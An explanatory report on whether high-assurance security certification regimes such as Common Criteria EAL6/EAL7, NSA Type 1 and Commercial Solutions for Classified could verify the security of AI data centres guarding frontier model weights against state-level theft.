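# High-assurance security certification and whether it can cover AI infrastructure

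## Weight theft by states and what certification means

In high-assurance security certification, a government agency, or a laboratory working under one, closely examines a security product to establish whether people can trust it against very capable attackers. Governments run several such regimes. Common Criteria is an international scheme that grades products by how deeply an evaluator has examined them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) certifies equipment that protects classified information, and US laboratories test devices that pass data between networks of different classification. Products certified at the highest levels tend to be small and slow to change.

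In the last few years, people who work on AI security have begun to look for the same level of trust in the data centres that hold frontier AI models, meaning the most capable models of their time. These data centres are much larger and less settled, and they most need to protect the models' weights.

### What a thief gets

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. In a frontier model they fill terabytes of storage, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organisation RAND (2024), argues for protecting weights ahead of other assets. It draws on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

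A thief who steals a model's weights doesn't have to train it, which takes enormous computing power, data and accumulated know-how. RAND cited cost estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs computers to run the model, and the study estimated that running it would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). He also needs the architecture, the plan of the model's computations, but may be able to infer it from the weights. His copy then runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

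Weights are also easier to defend than most secrets. An engineer can memorise an architecture, but nobody can memorise terabytes of weights, and few people ever need to read the full set.

States have reasons to steal model weights beyond avoiding the cost of training. The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group drafting a security standard for AI laboratories, mainly considers a laboratory close to automating AI research. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, argue that rival states would have strong incentives to acquire that laboratory's model or to stop others from having it.

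It is hard to know how often states have already tried to steal model weights. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND's study counted one known case, arguably two, in which a leading model leaked irreversibly, but these were a different kind of loss. The press reports behind that count concern models from Meta and Mistral that ended up online.

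There is better evidence that others want the capabilities of leading AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators it linked to Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). Anthropic alleged that the aim was distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. US agencies have accused six China-based firms of the same practice, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). These are accusations against companies rather than states, and distillation produces an imitation of a model, not a copy of its weights. More secure hardware would do little to stop distillation, because distillers use the model as customers.

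In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, doubts that AI companies would protect their weights well enough if left alone. He points out that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a compromise. For example, if a foreign power plants a backdoor for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. A company also falls behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they do not. If he is right, a company's own claims about its security are weak evidence, and an outside examination is worth more.

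### Security Level 5 and its attacker

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by what they can bring to a single operation, then defined a security level for defending against each. The lowest class is roughly one person with limited professional skill, a few days and $1,000. The highest, OC5 (for "operational capacity"), is roughly 1,000 people who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. They also have infrastructure and access their state built over decades, legal cover, and the power to intercept communications. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints these definitions and applies the same scale to the theft of research ideas.

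OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states care about most. Operations in the class below it, each with 100 people, one year and $10 million, are closer to routine, because the top cyber powers can run more than a hundred of them a year.

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the level meant for defending against billion-dollar operations. RAND defines it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by such institutions. The wording for SL4 is firmer, a system that "can likely thwart most standard operations". A system could therefore meet the SL5 definition without being certain to stop even most top-priority operations.

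Security people often price an attack, saying for instance that a way into a web browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. RAND warns that such budget figures are misleading for states, which can reuse tools they have already built many times at little extra cost. The defender therefore has to assume that the attacker holds several zero-days (flaws unknown to the maker and the wider security community) at any moment. This is why SL5 calls for eight independent layers of defence, compared with four at SL4. Each of the eight should hold even if the other seven have failed completely.

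The experts disagreed about the upper end of the scale. Some thought that the measures for SL3, the level against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, would already stop every attacker. Others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND took a middle position, and in 2024 it judged SL5 to be out of reach. But according to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), builders can now construct SL5 facilities from proven technology, provided that the facility only runs models that are already trained and its operators accept fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. Fixed software is a large concession for an industry that updates constantly.

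RAND calls its lists of measures benchmarks, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and advises security teams to consult them and then use their own judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the same warning about theirs. No agreed standard exists yet. The task force describes its text as a preliminary draft, and IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that US defence and intelligence agencies help to establish consensus guidelines for protecting weights and try them out in a government facility.

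### What RAND asks of the hardware

RAND's SL4 list includes a requirement that bears directly on certification. All hardware used on devices "must undergo source-code auditing and be validated as secure". RAND adds that network cards and graphics processing units (GPUs) are a particularly large gap. AI models train and run on GPUs, so the gap includes the chips where the weights are in use.

The two-sentence item does not specify who should do the auditing, what counts as validation, or whether a new firmware release requires a new audit. It also applies to SL5, because each level includes everything in the levels below.

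Elsewhere in the SL4 and SL5 lists RAND refers repeatedly to outside standards and outside checking, usually with a qualification.

| Level | What RAND asks for | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| SL4 | Confidential computing, in which a sealed area of the chip decrypts the weights and runs only audited, signed code | GPU versions in 2024 lacked protection against physical attack |
| SL4 | Security review of every application before it may run | Popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review, because they depend on so much other code |
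| SL4 | SLSA Level 3, a specification for tracing how software was built, for all software | It does not rule out malicious source code, and the company must check dependencies separately |
| SL4 | Controls on a par with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for cloud services | No need for FedRAMP certification |
| SL5 | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented intelligence | No need for government accreditation |
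| SL5 | Formal verification (machine-checked mathematical proof) of the hardware components critical to the weights' security | None |
| SL5 | A tamper-proof enclosure that meets FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules | May not be enough; the company should consult national security agencies |
| SL5 | Continuous vetting of any hardware from outside, and a recommendation from a highly reliable source | The national security community could supply a short list of trusted providers |

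RAND's enclosure item cites Security Level 6 of FIPS 140-3, which appears to be a mistake because the standard's highest level is Level 4.

RAND takes requirements from government schemes but twice waives official accreditation. This makes sense for advice to private companies, which may have no way to obtain it. But it leaves the company itself, or a firm it pays, to decide whether it has met the requirement. Neither list calls for a certificate from Common Criteria, the NSA or the cross-domain laboratories, although the short list of trusted hardware providers would resemble what those regimes produce.

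### Claims, certificates, authorizations and audits

Much confusion about AI security comes from treating "certified", "accredited" and "compliant" as synonyms. A security claim states what a product protects, against whom, and under what assumptions. For example, an examiner can test the claim that someone who records all the traffic on a cable cannot recover its content, as long as the keys stay secret and nobody opens the case. "This box is secure" is too vague to test because it specifies neither the attacker nor the assumptions.

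Assurance means the grounds for believing such a claim. It is separate from how good the security features are. Two boxes may use the same encryption algorithm, but a buyer has much better reason to trust one whose code independent experts have read in full than one whose code only the manufacturer has seen.

A network encryptor is the easiest way to see how the remaining terms fit together. It scrambles everything leaving one data centre and unscrambles it on arrival at another. Thiergart and colleagues want two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, on any network link between SL5 sites.

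Suppose a manufacturer submits its encryptor, running firmware version 4.2, to a laboratory for product certification. The target of evaluation is that model, with that firmware, in the configuration the laboratory examines. The evaluators study the design, run tests, try to break in, and report to a government body, which certifies, to a stated depth of examination, that the target meets the claims made for it. The certificate covers that target under the assumptions the manufacturer wrote down at the start.

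The technician who installs a certified device may leave it in a mode that the laboratory never tested, or run a second, unencrypted cable that bypasses it. The certificate remains valid in either case.

Next, an official decides whether the site may operate. The official considers the building, guards, staff and wiring along with the encryptors, and may accept a weakness in one place because something else makes up for it. This decision is called system authorization, or accreditation in ICD 705, the US rules for rooms that handle compartmented intelligence. It matters who makes the decision, and the task force's draft names the company's own chief security officer or site security manager as the accrediting authority.

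A year later, an auditor visits to check a list of requirements, such as running the approved firmware on the encryptors, changing the keys on schedule and keeping the logs. This is a compliance audit, which compares practice with written rules. The auditor does not take the encryptor apart or reopen the official's decision about risk.

Any of these steps can succeed while another fails. An official can authorize a site whose encryptor has no certificate, if he accepts the risk. An auditor can pass a site whose certified encryptor has a flaw that the laboratory missed. When the manufacturer releases version 4.3 to fix a flaw, the site has to choose between certified firmware with a known flaw and fixed firmware that the certificate doesn't cover, until someone extends the certificate to the new version.

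RAND's references to FedRAMP High and compartmented intelligence concern whole systems and the organisations that run them, while the demand for audited GPUs and network cards concerns products. A data centre could fully meet the requirements for systems and organisations even if nobody outside the manufacturer had read any of the GPU's firmware.

### The layers in question

Four layers of an AI data centre matter most here. GPU firmware runs on the chip's own control processors, starts the chip and helps enforce its protections. The driver is the software on the host computer that other programs use to reach the GPU. Cluster software spreads work across many machines and moves weights between storage and the chips. Boundary devices, such as encryptors and one-way data links, control what enters and leaves the protected network.

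Existing regimes already certify boundary devices. The other layers are much larger, change much faster, and are surrounded by a great deal of other code. Nevo writes that the codebases of leading AI laboratories can run to billions of lines.

A certificate for all four would still address only part of the danger. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, extortion and armed break-in, and stresses that strength against one category does not make up for a gap in another. Within that limit, the open questions are how much a certificate from the most demanding regimes proves about a product's resistance to an OC5 attacker, and whether any of those regimes could certify GPU firmware, drivers and cluster software that their makers revise every few weeks or months.

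The second difficulty appears in RAND's own lists. From SL3 upwards, production systems must install critical security updates, including firmware updates, within seven days. From SL4 upwards, the same hardware must also have passed a source-code audit. A company that took both rules literally would have a week to audit each urgent release of GPU firmware.

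## Common Criteria evaluation at EAL6 and EAL7

Common Criteria has the most public documentation of the regimes that certify products against strong attackers, so it is the best place to see what an outside audit involves. Government agencies from twelve countries, the NSA among them, jointly own the text, which ISO and IEC publish as ISO/IEC 15408. Laboratories use it to evaluate products ranging from passport chips to network switches.

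The evaluation assurance levels run from EAL1, "functionally tested", to EAL7, "formally verified design and tested". A level measures only assurance, so an EAL7 device may offer far less functionality than an EAL4 operating system. A plus sign, as in EAL6+, means that the developer added a requirement from outside the level or replaced one with a stricter version. A developer cannot claim a level after removing any of its requirements.

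### From security target to certificate

Green Hills Software, a Californian company, had its INTEGRITY-178B kernel evaluated between 2005 and 2008, and most of the steps are on the public record. A kernel is the core of an operating system and allocates memory and processor time to other programs.

The developer first writes the security target. For INTEGRITY-178B it covered 15 threats, eight policies and five assumptions, according to *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008), from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs Common Criteria in the US. One threat was a hostile program that reads or changes the kernel's code. One assumption was that the owner would protect the hardware in proportion to the value of the data on it. The evaluators judge the product only against the security target. The developer can leave out a threat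 unless a protection profile requires it, and the evaluation then doesn't cover that threat.

Next the developer hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the product against its specification, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria*. The developer pays the fee. In 2008, American laboratories had standing authority to evaluate products only at EAL1 to EAL4, and the US scheme decided case by case how to handle anything higher. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) did the laboratory work on INTEGRITY-178B and had to invent part of its method, because the protection profile for this type of kernel contained requirements for which Common Criteria had no existing procedure.

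The laboratory then reviews the design evidence, which consists of the source code, the internal design, descriptions of every interface, and records of how the developer's staff build the product and protect their premises. The evaluators check that the documents agree, so that a security function claimed in the security target also appears in the interface specification, the design, and the code.

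Green Hills had automated its whole test suite and recorded which code each test reached, to make sure the tests exercised every instruction and every branch. SAIC's evaluators built the product themselves, reran the full suite and read the tests' source code. They added few tests of their own, and most of those covered the configuration tools.

In the vulnerability analysis, the evaluators try to break into the product. An NSA team did the final round for INTEGRITY-178B, using the same kinds of tools as SAIC and some the NSA had built itself. The team concluded that the kernel resists an attacker with "high attack potential", the top grade on Common Criteria's scale of attacker effort. The public account of this work is three sentences long, and readers can't tell from it how long the team spent or what it tried.

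The evaluators give every unit of work a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. After a fail, they tell the developer what is wrong, the developer corrects the product or the paperwork, and the evaluators repeat the unit. The final report therefore contains only passes, and a reader can't see how many problems came up.

A certification body oversees the laboratory throughout the evaluation. For INTEGRITY-178B, five validators followed the evaluation and met three times as a panel to review the security target, the design and the tests. When an evaluation is complete, the certification body issues the certificate and publishes a certification report alongside the security target. The laboratory's detailed findings stay confidential. The published report carries a disclaimer that it is not an endorsement or warranty.

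### What EAL4, EAL6 and EAL7 require

The requirements below come from Common Criteria (2022), the edition that laboratories now use for most new evaluations. ISO and IEC published a second edition in April 2026. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) lists revised terminology and corrected mistakes as the main changes, and the final draft of that edition assigns each level the same requirements as the 2022 edition.

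| | EAL4 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design: interfaces | Complete specification | Complete semiformal specification, including error information | The same, plus a formal specification |
| Design: internal structure | Description down to individual modules | Complete semiformal description; layered code of minimal complexity | The same, plus a formal presentation of the high-level design |
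| Design: source code or circuit descriptions | Available for all security functions; evaluators study a subset | Complete mapping between code and design | As EAL6 |
| Design: security policy | No model | Formal model | As EAL6 |
| Life cycle: control of changes | Some automation; covers known problems | Full automation; also covers development tools | As EAL6 |
| Life cycle: development process | Developer identifies its security measures and defines its process | Developer also shows that the measures are sufficient | The same, with a process that the developer can measure |
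| Tests: depth | Against the basic design | Against the modules | Against the implementation itself |
| Tests: evaluators' check of the developer's results | A sample | A sample | All of them |
| Vulnerability analysis | Focused; product must resist "enhanced-basic" attack potential | Advanced and methodical; product must resist "high" attack potential | As EAL6 |

Vulnerability analysis, in the bottom row, matters most to anyone worried about attacks by states, and its requirements are the same at EAL6 and EAL7. EAL7 gives more reason to believe that the design is right, but it does not require evaluators to attack the product any harder.

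The requirements for the security target are the same from EAL2 to EAL7, so a higher level means a deeper check of the developer's claims, however limited those claims are. No level requires the developer to have a procedure for fixing flaws after the sale. The standard has a separate family of requirements for this, which developers often add voluntarily.

According to the standard, EAL4 is the highest level likely to be economically feasible to "retrofit to an existing product line". A product at EAL5 probably had that level as a goal from the start. EAL6 suits a "premium" product for high-risk situations, and EAL7 is in practice limited to products with "tightly focused security functionality". GPU drivers and cluster software are existing product lines that nobody designed with EAL6 in mind, so by this guidance their makers could expect to stop at EAL4.

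### Semiformal, formal and the policy model

Common Criteria has three styles of description. An informal description is ordinary prose. A semiformal description uses a notation with restricted syntax and a defined meaning, such as a state diagram or a table in which every column has a fixed meaning. A formal description uses such a notation based on established mathematics.

Semiformal notation makes gaps, such as a state the product can enter but never leave, easier to spot than prose does. With a formal description, someone can prove that a particular thing never happens.

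A formal security policy model describes the states a product can be in and the steps that lead from one state to another, and it defines what counts as secure. It includes a proof that no sequence of steps takes the product from a secure state to an insecure one.

Consider a device that should let data into a secret network and let nothing out. Let *x* stand for everything that arrives from the open network, *y* for everything that happens on the secret network, and *L*(*x*, *y*) for everything that an observer on the open network can see. The policy is then:

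*L*(*x*, *y*) = *L*(*x*, *y′*) for every *x* and every pair *y*, *y′*.

Noninterference means that nothing that happens on the secret side affects what the observer sees. The developer proves this property by showing that it holds when the device starts and that no single step breaks it.

The proof covers only what *L* includes. If *L* includes the data on the cable but omits the timing of the signals, a device that leaks secrets through timing can still pass. The proof is also about a model of the product, so the developer has to show that the two match. At EAL6 only the policy model is formal, and the developer argues for the match with semiformal documents. EAL7 adds a formal specification and a formal high-level design, and the developer has to formally demonstrate that these correspond.

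Below the high-level design, both levels rely on semiformal documents, code reading and testing. Neither requires a proof about the source code such as the one researchers produced for the seL4 kernel. EAL7's official name, "formally verified design and tested", reflects this limit.

### A separation kernel

INTEGRITY-178B is a separation kernel. It divides a computer into partitions, each running its own programs, and lets the partitions communicate only along paths that a system architect has written into a configuration file. This lets one processor handle data of different sensitivity without mixing it.

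NIAP's validators recorded what Green Hills left out, though they gave no count of lines of code. The kernel has no file system, command line or user logins, and the evaluated version includes no device drivers. A customer who needs a driver has to run it in a partition, outside the evaluated code, so the certificate would not cover a GPU driver. The certificate covers one software version on one model of plug-in card with one type of PowerPC processor.

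The evaluation relies heavily on assumptions, including that the owner provides physical security and trustworthy administrators. The security target lists covert channels, which pass information through side effects such as timing, as a threat, but it also assumes that programs are trustworthy enough not to exploit any that remain. The kernel can narrow these channels with some loss of speed. Customers who need to keep them below a specific capacity have to do further analysis with material that Green Hills supplies under contract.

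SAIC found that INTEGRITY-178B met the "High Robustness" requirements of a US protection profile for separation kernels but did not technically satisfy any EAL, because the profile mixed standard requirements with its own. NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software IN-ICR750-0402-GH01_Rel INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2011) reports the same finding for a later version. Yet NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) for that version lists the assurance level as "EAL 6+, High Robustness", and people usually describe the product as certified at EAL6+. The label is fair shorthand for the depth of the examination, but a buyer who read only the certificate would not learn that the product technically satisfied no EAL.

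The two reports differ on whether the product's security depends on the PCI bus that the card plugs into, the shared connection through which a computer's add-on devices communicate. In 2008 the validators wrote that, apart from drawing power, the product had no security dependency on the bus or on anything connected to it. In 2011, for the same model of card and processor, they wrote that it might be necessary to trust some of the other devices on the bus. The reason is probably that PCI devices can read and write memory without going through the processor. The same question applies to the GPUs used for AI, which connect to their host computers through PCI Express, a descendant of the same bus.

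### Data diodes

A data diode is a one-way link. In the usual design, a light source on one side sends signals down an optical fibre to a detector on the other, and the receiving side has no light source to reply with. The claim that data can't travel backwards rests largely on physics.

Fox Crypto, a company in Delft, the Netherlands, has held EAL7+ certificates for its Fort Fox data diode for most of the period since 2010. SERTIT, the Norwegian certification body, had first certified the device at EAL4+ in its *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD2* (3 March 2010). Gedrojc's 18-page *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (3 June 2010) sets out the claims for EAL7+. The Dutch EAL7+ certificate for a version called FFHDD2+ ran from 16 June 2010 to September 2019, according to *Comparing certificates* in sec-certs' public certificate database.

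Its successor, FFHDD3, has been certified at least twice. TÜV Rheinland Nederland's *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10*, a certificate from 2018 judging by its number, is for EAL7 with two additions, one of them the procedure for fixing flaws. TrustCB's certificate of the same title covers the same model at the same level, with the same additions. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) sets out all the claims made for the device in 24 pages.

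Arbit Cyber Defence Systems, another European maker, also has a diode at EAL7+. TÜViT evaluated it, and the diode's certificate was the first at that level under the German scheme, according to the company's *Arbit Data Diode is EAL7+ by TÜViT*. Arbit later announced a recertification, which it said applies to "the evaluated hardware platform".

That limit matters because a working installation needs more than the diode. Ordinary file transfers require the receiver to confirm that data arrived, which a one-way link makes impossible. Suppliers therefore place a server on each side to communicate with its own network. These servers are ordinary computers running ordinary software, and a certificate for the diode hardware does not cover them.

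### Smartcard chips

Smartcard chips are the largest group of products certified at EAL6+. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has certified chips from Infineon and NXP at that level for bank cards, passports and similar products. Such a chip is a small computer with its own processor, cryptographic circuits and memory of perhaps a few megabytes or less.

Makers of security chips mostly base their security targets on a shared protection profile, which BSI certified in 2014. It requires only EAL4, plus the most demanding vulnerability analysis and better evidence of security at the factory. Makers who reach EAL6+ choose to exceed these requirements.

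Unlike a kernel or a diode, which relies on its owner to keep intruders away from the hardware, a smartcard chip has to protect its keys from someone who holds it in a laboratory. The threats in the profile include probing the circuits with fine needles, inferring keys from variations in power consumption, and forcing errors, for example with a laser or a voltage spike. Researchers have still found flaws in certified chips. The profile assumes that the companies that package and personalise the chip after delivery protect it, and that the software later loaded on it handles secrets properly.

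The software that runs on the chip gets its own evaluation, usually at a lower level, so the programs that do the customer's work are examined less thoroughly than the chip beneath them. sec-certs' *Common Criteria* lists certificates that the French scheme issued in 2026 for an electronic passport application by the firm IN Smart Identity. Each configuration of the application has a separate certificate, at EAL4+ or EAL5+.

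Smartcards show that one certificate can build on another. Evaluators of the application reuse the results from the chip's evaluation, and the 2022 edition of Common Criteria includes a package of requirements for this. Reuse works because the boundary between chip and application is stable and well documented, and because the chip maker supplies detailed guidance on programming the chip securely.

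### Small, stable and narrow

These products differ widely in their technology, but all of them are small, and the standard nearly requires this. From EAL6 up, the developer has to keep the product's internals minimally complex and map all of the code to the design. Both tasks become much harder as the code grows, and it may be impossible to write a formal model of a large product with many features.

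Products certified at EAL6 and EAL7 also do jobs that hardly change. A data diode had the same purpose in 2023 as in 2010. Chip makers release new designs, but a passport chip's role stays the same for many years. INTEGRITY-178B grew out of software for aircraft, where a customer may keep one version for a long time. In July 2009, eleven months after the first certificate, the US scheme extended the certification to a processor card for the Joint Strike Fighter, as the maintenance record in sec-certs' *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* shows.

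Each claim is narrow and holds only if other people do their part. The diode's certificate does not cover the servers beside it, and the kernel's does not cover the programs in the partitions. This is reasonable for a component, but a building full of EAL7 products may still be easy to steal from.

Common Criteria has a method for combining certified parts, the composed assurance packages. The strictest of the three is called "methodically composed, tested and reviewed", which resembles the name of EAL4, "methodically designed, tested and reviewed". None of the packages has a name that resembles those of EAL6 or EAL7, which suggests that the standard's drafters did not expect anyone to assemble a large system at those levels.

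Some AI infrastructure components fit this description, including the chip that checks a server's firmware at startup and the one-way links and encryptors at the edge of the network. GPU firmware is a harder case, but a small part that only handles keys and checks signatures might qualify if the maker could isolate it from the rest.

### How long it takes and what it costs

Few dated documents show how long an EAL6 or EAL7 evaluation takes. The best evidence concerns INTEGRITY-178B. Evaluation of its source code began in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *Integrity OS awarded first high-robustness evaluation* (2008). SAIC finished in April 2008, the NSA finished its attack testing in August, and NIAP dated its report 1 September 2008. Without a starting month, the total can only be narrowed to between 32 and 44 months.

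The first evaluation may not be typical, because this was the first operating system at that level under the US scheme and the evaluators were developing their method as they went. The protection profile they used was not final until June 2007, when the work was well under way. But the second evaluation, of a new version of the same kernel on the same card, was not quick either. SAIC completed it in September 2010, and NIAP's report followed on 31 January 2011, 29 months after the first report. The second evaluation's starting date is not public.

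Fox Crypto's diode was evaluated faster. Its Dutch EAL7+ certificate came only 15 weeks after the Norwegian report at EAL4+, although the two evaluations must have overlapped. The Dutch certificate number contains "09", which probably means the project opened in 2009. If so, the evaluation took at most 18 months. The device had almost no behaviour to examine, and its developer had just gathered much of the evidence for another scheme.

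No public figure appears to exist for what any developer paid for an EAL6 or EAL7 evaluation. The certificates and reports for these products do not include the cost, and the companies have commercial reasons to keep it private.

The cost and time figures that people usually quote for evaluation come from a 2006 report on NIAP by the US Government Accountability Office. They range from roughly $100,000 and a few months at EAL2 to several hundred thousand dollars and as long as two years at EAL4. Articles and presentations have repeated them ever since, often without the date. The figures describe a US scheme that no longer certifies products by assurance level, and there is no sound way to extrapolate from them to EAL7. At the upper levels the developer also has to write the formal model and restructure its code, which may well cost more than the laboratory's fees.

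The slowest of these evaluations took about three years, roughly 150 times as long as RAND's seven-day window for critical updates. Even the diode's evaluation could have taken dozens of times as long as that window.

### Who accepts the certificates

An EAL7 certificate has much less official force outside the country that issued it. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, member countries accept one another's certificates so that developers don't have to repeat the work in every market. Since 2014 this has generally applied only up to EAL2, which requires resistance to attackers with "basic" potential. Before then the limit was EAL4. The Dutch diode certificate from TÜV Rheinland Nederland lists the EAL2 limit and a higher limit of EAL4 under SOG-IS, an agreement among European agencies.

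A foreign government may still rely on the remaining work, but it has not promised to. Governments appear unwilling to bind themselves to another country's judgement when the threat is another state. The exceptions are smartcard chips and a few other kinds of hardware, for which SOG-IS members agreed to recognise higher levels after their laboratories had spent years working out shared attack methods.

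Common Criteria certification now has a basis in EU law. The EU cybersecurity certification scheme on Common Criteria (EUCC) is voluntary and builds on the SOG-IS framework, according to *EUCC Certification Scheme*, a page from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. All EU member states recognise EUCC certificates, which are graded "substantial" or "high" based on the depth of the vulnerability analysis rather than on the EAL. The French smartcard certificates of 2026 are EUCC certificates, valid for five years.

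By contrast, the US began moving in about 2009 from assurance levels to protection profiles written for particular types of product, such as network devices or mobile phones. Each profile lists the functions that every product of its type must have and the exact tests that a laboratory must run. This made evaluations shorter and easier to compare, but also shallower. The sec-certs database lists a June 2026 US certificate for Juniper's network switch software at EAL1, valid for two years. The standard recommends EAL1 where "the threats to security are not viewed as serious", although the profile's tests go beyond what that label implies.

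In 2011 the US scheme also withdrew the protection profile under which INTEGRITY-178B had passed. It argued that conformance to the profile alone gave too little confidence that a larger system containing the kernel would protect national security information. The objection was to relying on a component's certificate for assurance about the whole system, not to the quality of the evaluation. The same limitation would apply to a certified component in an AI data centre.

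A developer can't get around the US rules by asking for a deeper examination, because American profiles require exact conformance. Under this Common Criteria requirement, an evaluation can't go beyond the scope of the profile. Exact-conformance evaluations can still start under the previous edition of the standard until the end of 2026, according to *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a summary of the transition rules by the testing laboratory atsec. Other evaluations have not been able to start under that edition since June 2024.

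A GPU maker that wanted an EAL6 certificate today would have to apply to a scheme outside the US, most likely in Europe. It would have to show its source code to a foreign laboratory and certification body, and the US government would be bound to recognise the result only up to EAL2.

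## NSA certification of products for classified information

The NSA approves the encryption equipment that protects the US government's classified data, and it does so by two routes. In the first, it works with a manufacturer on a single device and certifies it as a Type 1 product. In the second, Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), it approves designs in which two commercial products each encrypt the same data. The NSA now considers CSfC first when a government customer needs protection, but it tells customers that CSfC "has not replaced Type 1".

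### Type 1 products

According to Curtiss-Wright (2023), a maker of defence electronics, a Type 1 product is a device or system that the NSA has certified for encrypting classified information, up to Top Secret, when "appropriately keyed". The best-known examples are General Dynamics' TACLANE network encryptors, which sit between a classified network and an outside line.

The NSA chooses which products to evaluate, whereas under Common Criteria a manufacturer can simply pay for an evaluation. NSA's *Commercial COMSEC Evaluation Program*, a 2012 description of the scheme for communications security equipment, lists ten steps. The manufacturer contacts the agency's business office, fills in a questionnaire and, if there is a business case, submits a detailed proposal. The NSA weighs the proposal against national needs because it has limited staff for evaluations. It signs a legal agreement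 only after accepting the product, then carries out a security evaluation with the manufacturer and certifies the result.

According to Curtiss-Wright, Type 1 products are available only to US government users, their contractors and certain federally sponsored activities, all subject to arms export rules. An AI company without a government contract or sponsor therefore can't buy Type 1 encryptors for the link between its data centres.

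The NSA is involved well before the final test. Its *Commercial Satellite Protection Program* (2008), a branch of the same scheme for satellite makers, offers design guidance as well as evaluation. The agency also approves the algorithms, one family of which is classified. The keys usually come through the government too, and the NSA runs the system that produces and distributes them. An organisation that uses these keys needs a registered account and a custodian who keeps track of every key and device.

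The NSA doesn't publish its criteria. Fandom's *Type 1 product*, a volunteer-written wiki entry and so a weak source, lists tests of the cryptography, the security functions, tamper resistance, emissions, and the security of manufacture and distribution. For a network encryptor, the cryptographic tests would cover the algorithm and how the device generates and stores keys. Tamper resistance limits what a thief can learn from a stolen unit. The emissions tests, known as TEMPEST, check whether the device's electrical and radio signals carry traces of the unencrypted data.

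Evaluators also need to know how the device fails. An encryptor's most damaging failure is a broken part that lets unencrypted data out on the side meant for encrypted data, so the device has to shut down when it can no longer encrypt.

The detailed requirements for Type 1 products are in the Information Assurance Security Requirements Directive, an NSA document that is not public. The NSA does not use them in writing the protection profiles for commercial products, so a CSfC component meets different requirements, not a lighter version of the Type 1 ones. The NSA also does not publish anything like the Common Criteria certification report for a Type 1 product, so outsiders can't find out which attacks the evaluators tried and have to trust the agency's judgement.

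Type 1 equipment is also troublesome to own because the rules treat it as classified or controlled even when it holds no keys. *Cryptographic High Value Products*, an instruction from the US Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), created a category with lighter handling rules for equipment that protects data up to Secret. These products use only unclassified algorithms but still go through Type 1 development and certification, according to *Cryptographic High Value Product (CHVP) Encryption*, a page from General Dynamics Mission Systems, which sells them.

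### Commercial Solutions for Classified, step by step

Under CSfC, several parties split the work that the NSA leads for a Type 1 product. The manufacturer first builds its product to a NIAP-approved protection profile and gets it certified through the Common Criteria process. The NSA makes some of the profile's optional requirements mandatory for CSfC, so a certified product can still be ineligible.

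The manufacturer then fills in a questionnaire for each product and signs an agreement with the NSA, in which it promises to fix vulnerabilities promptly. An early edition of NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook* also required the manufacturer to give the agency enough information to make a decision about risk, and to keep cooperating as long as the product was in use.

NSA can reject a product that passes the tests. According to its *CSfC Components List*, the agency also considers the manufacturer's record of fixing flaws, its supply chain, any foreign ownership or influence, and "any other relevant information available to NSA". That last item presumably includes intelligence, which a commercial laboratory does not have.

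If the NSA accepts the product, it adds the exact model and software version to the components list, which it updates every two to three weeks. A NIAP listing lasts two years, and a maintenance review can add one more, according to *CSfC Overview*, NSA briefing slides by Dunker and Green. Juniper's EX4100 switches, certified on 2 April 2024, received such an extension exactly two years later.

The customer, a US government department or agency, chooses products from the list and combines them according to a capability package. The NSA writes each package as a reference design with configuration rules, without naming any manufacturer. The four approved packages cover mobile devices, campus wireless networks, connections between sites, and stored data. The NSA reviews them twice a year.

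Finally, the customer registers its installation with the NSA by submitting a compliance checklist, network diagrams, an account of how it will operate the system, and test results. The customer's authorizing official signs the registration after confirming that the checklist is accurate. If the NSA finds that the installation complies, it sends a letter that is valid for one year. At each renewal, the customer must meet the current version of the capability package and replace any products that the NSA has moved to its archived list.

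A senior NSA official, the Deputy National Manager for National Security Systems, accepts the risk inherent in the published design, and the customer's official is responsible for building the system to that design and keeping it that way.

### Why CSfC needs two independent layers

Commercial encryptors have more features than a data diode and get a much shallower examination than a Type 1 product. The NSA therefore assumes that any one of them may contain a serious flaw, and it requires two layers of encryption, one inside the other, so that a single vulnerability does not expose the data.

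As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of having a working attack on the outer product and the same chance for the inner one. If the two chances are independent, the chance of having both is 1%. But if there is a 3% chance that the attacker knows a flaw in code that both products share, the chance of having attacks on both is at least 3%, however good each product is otherwise. A second layer therefore adds much less protection if it shares code with the first.

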